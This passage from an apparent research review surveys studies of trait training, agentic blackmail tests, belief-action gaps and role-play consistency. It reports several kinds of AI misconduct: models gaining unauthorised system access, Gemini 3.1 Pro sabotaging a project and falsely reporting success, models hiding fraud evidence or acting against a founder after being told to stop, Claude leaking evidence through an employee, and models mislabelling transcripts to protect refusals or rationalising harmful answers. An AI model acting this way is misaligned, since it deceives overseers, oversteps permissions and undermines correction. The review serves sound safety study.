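Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes the more successful one. The researchers wrote a short list of traits for Gemini 3 Flash, generated requests for difficult advice, and had a larger Gemini model answer them and refine its answers. Fine-tuning on these chats improved conduct in all four safety tests, including a version of the agentic scenes and one where a user with delusions tries to win the model's agreement. The gains ranged from mild to significant. Training on documents before the chats helped in most of the tests. The team spent many weeks without a positive result. Early versions of the model could recite the traits but did not reliably act on them in conversation.

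The team also found that such training can go wrong. When it tried to teach the model to ask for clarification of vague requests, the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to always ask. Training on chats without tools also made the model worse at using tools. In an agentic test, a model that doesn't send a threat only because it failed to use the email tool can appear to have refused to misbehave.

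Anthropic's experiment could also have that second fault, since the advice data consisted only of chats. In the sample reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues give from a model trained on advice, the model lists five options, including blackmail, which it rejects as manipulative. It decides to accept the shutdown because the company's leaders have approved it through a proper process. This doesn't look like a failure to use tools, but one sample can't rule out the fault in other runs.

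*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that the reasons given for a constitution's rules made little difference. The researchers gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b one of three constitutions, each with the same five rules. The first gave no reasons, and the second said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from a commitment to America, saying, for example, that the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. The researchers trained the models on documents, then on chats, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded following the constitution.

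All three models learned the rules, but none improved on the agentic blackmail scenes. The two trained without a deeper reason for the rules took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third took them about as often as the original. All three scored about the same on tests of honesty.

This counts against a general claim that any reason helps, but it is weaker evidence against Anthropic's result, because national advantage is an odd reason for honesty and doesn't obviously forbid blackmail. All three constitutions also told the model to favour America. If the scenes gave the AI the goal of serving American interests, as in Anthropic's sample, the training may have strengthened the motive for resisting shutdown. The reasons were also in the constitution, while Anthropic's comparison varied what the assistant wrote in its replies.

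Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for breaking a rule, using a grader that gave high scores for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the models with constitutions to 60%. By step 120 the rates were about the same. The models with constitutions had also learned to argue that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". Their reasoning included such an argument before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training.

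A model trained on transcripts of good reasoning can learn to justify the wrong action if later rewards favour that action. A reader who saw only how often each model discussed its rules might mistakenly conclude that the model that discussed them more was more principled.

### Newer models in other scenes

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail scenes, but that score does not show that a model will behave well elsewhere. In the summer of 2026, during cybersecurity tests that ran without the usual safeguards, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet in a fourth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do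 harm for the sake of a narrow task.

Lynch and colleagues tested models in simulated workplaces to find further faults, with an AI auditor playing the other characters. They ran most scenes 20 times per model. They had adjusted the scenes until some model failed, often a particular Claude or Gemini model, so the results are evidence that a fault exists but not a fair basis for ranking the models.

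In one scene, the model works on a research project that will remove another AI's ability to report on itself. The model has objected, and the project leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one run it made the procedure ineffective by replacing a data file with zeros, then reported success. No Claude model hid its interference, but several blocked or altered the work without permission and then told the team. Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs, Opus 4.8 in 5 and Opus 4.7 in 2.

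In another scene, a founder who is closing his company hides from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. The newer Claude models did comparatively well. Opus 4.8 altered company records to hide evidence in 1 run of 20 and Sonnet 4.6 in none, compared with 13 for GPT-5.5 and 20 for DeepSeek V4. Some models went too far in acting against the founder. In one run, GPT-5.5 first helped him, then found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors from his laptop after he had told it to stop.

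In the third case, set in a fictional version of Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 finds signs that the company is about to publish a misleading safety result. It raises the matter with its managers, who tell it to drop the issue. After the company publishes the result, Claude tries to email outside auditors, but the system blocks the message. It then gives a nervous junior employee the evidence, tells her which outside channels are open to her, and helps her word a post that looks like an innocent question. It also tells her repeatedly that she doesn't have to act. Most of these steps look reasonable on their own, so the researchers had no reliable way to count how often models do this.

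In the clearest experiment, each model read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order to help cause distress to AI subjects or to support mass surveillance. The model had to label whether the assistant had followed its operator's instructions, and the right label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied only what they said would happen to the labels, and ran 90 trials per model for each version.

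| Model | Wrong labels if "non-compliant" leads to training against refusal | Wrong labels if "compliant" leads to training against compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The transcripts and the correct answers were the same in both columns, so the stated consequence must have changed the labels. GPT-5.5 gave wrong labels in 11.1% of trials in the first version. But the transcripts all showed Claude defending values that Claude models hold, and other models might mislabel transcripts about their own values.

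A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. Claude's constitution recommends declining in such a case. Yet when the researchers added an official option to decline, Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of trials.

These models gave false information to the people they worked for to protect conduct they considered ethical, rather than blackmailing anyone to save themselves. Training that rewards ethical deliberation could encourage this if a model learns to weigh values but gives too little weight to honesty towards its operator. The experiments don't show that it does, because nobody compared versions of the same model with and without such training.

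The researchers also tested the auditor by asking it to write a report on the assistant at the end of a session and then add a label. In one session, Opus 4.6 accurately described the assistant's refusal to run an experiment, then labelled the assistant compliant. It mislabelled all ten of its sessions when an honest label would have led to training against refusal, and none when the consequence was reversed.

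## The grid world: stating the right choice and making another

The false labels protected refusals that matched the models' own values, but a model can also act against its own correct description when it gains nothing by doing so. In a small puzzle, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b walked into a wall, although it answered correctly when asked whether the wall was there. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the puzzle to separate three causes of a bad move: the model may misread its situation, prefer the wrong outcome, or fail to act on what it has read and what it prefers.

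### A key, a locked door and four moves

The model receives a 9-by-9 text map with walls, a key, a goal and a locked door on the way to the goal. It must collect the key, pass through the door and reach the goal. Each turn, it sees the whole map and whether it holds the key, but no record of earlier turns. It writes out its reasoning and then moves left, right, up or down. Because the model sees the whole map and none of its past moves, its mistakes can't come from self-delusion about a hidden fact or from copying the previous move.

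Okcu and colleagues recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also made the model choose a move straight away, before any reasoning.

Small classifiers, called probes, were trained on the network's internal activity to estimate what the model took its situation to be. They predict the model's cell on the map, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. Their combined output, called the decoded belief, is a probability for each of the 142 possible situations. Before the model reasoned, the probes always got the key and the door right in situations excluded from their training. They identified the exact cell only 34.8% of the time, but their best guess was at most one step away in 95.5% of cases.

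The researchers inferred the model's values from its choices. They assumed that it is more likely to make moves that lead to situations it values:

P(move) ∝ exp(value of the situation the move leads to)

They then looked for the values that made the recorded moves most probable. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from actions to the preferences behind them. The belief-action gap combines the two estimates:

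gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

Both expected values are averages over the decoded belief.

Suppose the model could be in cell A or cell B and can go right or up. From A, going right is worth 1 and going up is worth 0. From B, the values are reversed. If the decoded belief gives A a probability of 0.8, going right has an expected value of 0.8 and going up has an expected value of 0.2, so a model that goes up has a gap of 0.6.

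A second quantity measures how much the model would gain from knowing its cell before it moved. It could always earn 1 with that knowledge but can expect at most 0.8 without it, so the gain is 0.2.

| Probability of cell A | Move | Gap | Value of knowing the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Up | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | Up | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | Right | 0 | 0.4 |

### A smaller gap and a vaguer belief

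| Average over all 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the situation | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief (higher is less certain) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves matched its decoded belief better, but that belief was less certain. The probes now identified the exact cell only 13.1% of the time. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent without giving the model a sharper estimate of where it is. However, the probes were applied to the last few tokens before the move, which may mainly encode the decision, and the position may be easier to find elsewhere.

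Some of the drop in the gap may come from vaguer beliefs rather than better moves. In the example with two cells, a model that goes up both times has a gap of 0.6 under the sharper belief and 0.2 under the vaguer one. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning. In new situations, these values predicted 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after it. Random guessing among four moves would get 25%. A poor fit can produce a large gap even if the model acts on its beliefs. Scoring both moves under the same belief and the same values would show how much of the drop remains.

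The evidence from the walls is more direct but very small. The researchers examined 13 decisions, most of them chosen because they had gone wrong. In three, the model moved towards a wall, but when asked separately about the same map, it correctly reported each time that the way was blocked. In a larger set of 33 situations, it answered 93.9% of questions about neighbouring walls correctly. But asking about a wall directs the model to it, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the information when it moved.

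The researchers also tracked the model's preferred move during its reasoning in 1,276 decisions, by repeatedly stopping it and making it choose. The preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. These changes rarely came with a correction about the map. The researchers checked 682 of them, and only 14 came with a change in whether the model answered questions about the current situation correctly.

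The written reasoning strongly affected the move. When the researchers paired one decision's map with reasoning from another decision, the model gave the other decision's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made on that map only 0.13 to 0.17. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, adding one sentence that recommended its second choice always changed its preference. When that probability was above 0.95, the added sentence still changed its preference in 62.5% of cases.

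Changing the network's internal activity was much less effective. The researchers found activity that indicated how settled the model's choice was, but shifting that activity towards a particular move produced the move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random shift of equal size. Information that a probe can read may therefore have little influence on the action, at least at the places they tested.

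### Finding the better move inside the network

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b and two Qwen2.5 models on 5-by-5 mazes in which the player sees only the neighbouring cells and a record of those seen earlier. They trained a probe to predict, from each model's internal state, how far each possible move would leave the player from the goal. In new mazes, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of situations. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

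The probe had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on the right answers. It might have combined information that the network stores but never combines itself. But the probe also did well where the player had to go around an obstacle, so it wasn't just measuring the straight-line distance to the goal.

As in the earlier puzzle, pushing the network's activity in the direction that the probe reads had little reliable effect. Luo and colleagues got better results by changing the activity based on how it normally differs when one move is worth more than another. This raised the smaller Qwen model's success rate in the mazes from 14% to 30%, and the other two models' rates by 6 and 9 percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from their program also replacing moves into known walls with the valid move the probe rated highest. But average scores also rose in a simulated web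 shop, from 0.358 to 0.452 for the larger Qwen model.

### The right calculation and the wrong button

A model can also write out the correct choice just before making another, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. Schmied and colleagues measured this gap in the largest of their Gemma 2 models, again using buttons with different payouts. They asked the model to follow a standard rule called UCB, which adds a bonus to each button's average payout and picks the button with the highest total. The bonus is larger for buttons the player has tried less often.

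The model had to write down the rule, calculate the totals and then press a button. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations, but pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of them, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

The models seem to struggle mainly with trying something new. When a program made sure every button had been pressed once, the same model came close to the rule's results. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning also helped. After this training, the smallest Gemma model tried 12% more of the buttons but still explored too little.

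Behaviour cloning worked surprisingly well. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 32,000 recorded games played by UCB, and it did about as well as UCB, whether or not the recordings included the calculations. As with the experts that Lampinen and colleagues' models imitated, everything UCB learns appears in the recorded games. Training by prediction can therefore teach a model to act well in the same kind of task where a model without this training acts against its own calculations.

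### Pacifists and aggressive sociopaths

A model may also describe a character well but make the same decisions it would make without the character. In an early example, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national-security experts with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a wargame. The 214 experts formed 48 teams and advised a US president during a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Over two rounds, they could choose from 21 actions, such as holding fire or firing at Chinese vessels. In the simulated games, the model wrote a discussion among six players and then gave the team's choices.

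The models chose many actions about as often as the experts did, with no significant difference on 16 of the 21 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But describing all the players on a team as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to any model's choices in either round.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that the descriptions had no effect. A single model also wrote every player's lines, and its players rarely disagreed, so the result may apply more to simulated committees than to a model playing one person. The result also covers only models from 2024 and earlier.

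### Asking the character first

In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested models on the Trust Game, in which a player has $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner decides how much to return. The researchers first asked two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2 27B to predict how age, political views and other attributes would affect trust. They then had each model play the game as 50 different people.

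They compared the predicted and actual orderings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. The median was between 0.49 and 0.80, depending on the model. Explaining the game before asking for the predictions did not raise the medians, which were then between 0.40 and 0.50. These figures are rough, because an attribute with only two values, such as citizenship, can only score 1 or −1. When predicting dollar amounts, the models also badly overestimated how much some traits would matter.

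Reminding the models of their own predictions during the game made the Llama models more consistent. The correlation between their predictions and their play rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in the larger model and from 0.40 to 1.00 in the smaller one. In Gemma, the correlation fell from 0.40 to almost zero. When the researchers supplied altered predictions instead, the correlation between those predictions and the models' play never exceeded 0.40. In a version with several rounds, most models predicted their own moves less accurately the further ahead those moves were.

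*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared personality questionnaires with behavior in 12 models. The tasks included a card game that measures risk-taking, and moral dilemmas in which the model could change its answer to agree with a user. Only about 24% of the links between a questionnaire trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, about what chance would give. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of its links went in the expected direction.

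Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their questionnaire scores for agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks, because a character can be kind and still keep to a moral judgement, although agreeable people may be more likely to give in on average.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which the mismatch remained with a questionnaire designed for language models, which suggests that using questionnaires written for people doesn't fully explain it. *ActTraitBench* (2026) similarly reports that 12 of 14 models given a personality to play departed from it more in their decisions than in their questionnaire answers. A prompt that made the model identify the trait, interpret the situation and plan its action reduced the mismatch by 21% on average.

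### What the model would have done anyway

Even when a model's conduct fits a character, the character's description may have had little effect on it. A model that refuses a bribe while playing an honest official might have refused without the role. *ANIMASK* (2026) checks for this by removing the description and asking the model to decide again at the same point in the story. Much of the conduct that fitted the characters was also what the model did by default. Models could describe their characters' traits accurately in interviews and still make the default decision. Across 546 character-model pairings, the rank correlation between interview accuracy and the role's effect on decisions was between −0.22 and 0.09.

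The descriptions did change some decisions. When a role called for crossing a line, five of the models did so in 79% to 87% of cases and a GPT model in 64%. In *PEPA* (2026), personality clearly affected the actions of a robot controlled partly by a language model. When each personality was given the same situation ten times, the lazy one mostly chose to rest and save energy, while the playful one divided its choices between exploring and looking after itself.

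"Lazy" directly describes the choice between resting and moving, while agreeableness is only indirectly related to a moral dilemma. Descriptions may affect behavior more reliably when they name it. The pacifists in the wargame don't fit this explanation, though newer models might play them differently.

Most tests of role-play would miss the problem because, according to *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), they mainly check whether the text sounds like the character. A model could pass such a test with a convincing speech about peace and then order the same strike as before.

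### Does training by prediction cause the gap?

None of these experiments compared models that differed only in how much they had learned by prediction, so they can't show that such learning causes the mismatch between what models say and do. A model that predicted people perfectly would reproduce a similar mismatch, because people's actions also differ from their statements. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a values questionnaire and realistic dilemmas, and found only a limited match between stated values and choices in both groups.

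A model may also be bad at predicting itself. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model's pre-training text can't contain records of the model's own behaviour, because the text predates the model. To say what it would do as an agent, the model would have to simulate both the situation and itself. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models questions such as whether changing a prompt would change their answer. The models had some skill but made systematic mistakes. Reinforcement learning improved their predictions, but the improvement didn't consistently seem to come from access to their own decision process.

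Later training can also restrict which roles a model plays well. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, had five models play 211 characters and found that all five played immoral characters worse. They then compared one OLMo model before and after preference training, using scenes with several characters. Scenes with mostly immoral characters scored 4.53 points lower than the others before the training and 7.63 points lower after it. The scores came from GPT-4o, which could favour moral characters, but human raters found the same overall trend. Preference training can't be the only cause, since part of the difference was there before it.

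In one experiment, training a model to predict human choices made its own choices more consistent with its estimates. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) used a game in which an attacker estimates how well each target is guarded and then chooses whether to attack one. Before fine-tuning, the model almost always attacked the target it had called the most likely to be guarded. Fine-tuning on a small sample of human responses reduced how often it did this by more than half. The original model made this error so consistently that it may have misunderstood the task, in which case the human examples could have helped by clarifying the rules.

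Training on prediction could still leave a mismatch between the choice a model states and the one it makes, because decisions get little weight in the loss. Suppose a demonstration contains 199 tokens in which a pacifist explains her views and one that records her vote against a strike. A model predicts the explanation as well as possible but gives the vote a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. Its extra loss is log 9, or 2.20, which averages only 0.011 per token over the 200 tokens. As with the driving networks, a model with a low held-out loss could have a serious fault in its conduct.

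To test this, researchers could train three copies of one model on the same characters. The first would train only on interviews, the second on interviews followed by decisions, and the third on the same text as the second, with the decisions weighted more heavily in the loss. The researchers would then ask each copy to make new decisions in character and compare its choices with the model's default choices. If the interview-only copy described the characters as well as the other copies but made the default choices, the missing decisions would be a likely cause. If it chose in character anyway, that would agree with Anthropic's finding that training on advice alone can improve conduct in blackmail tests.
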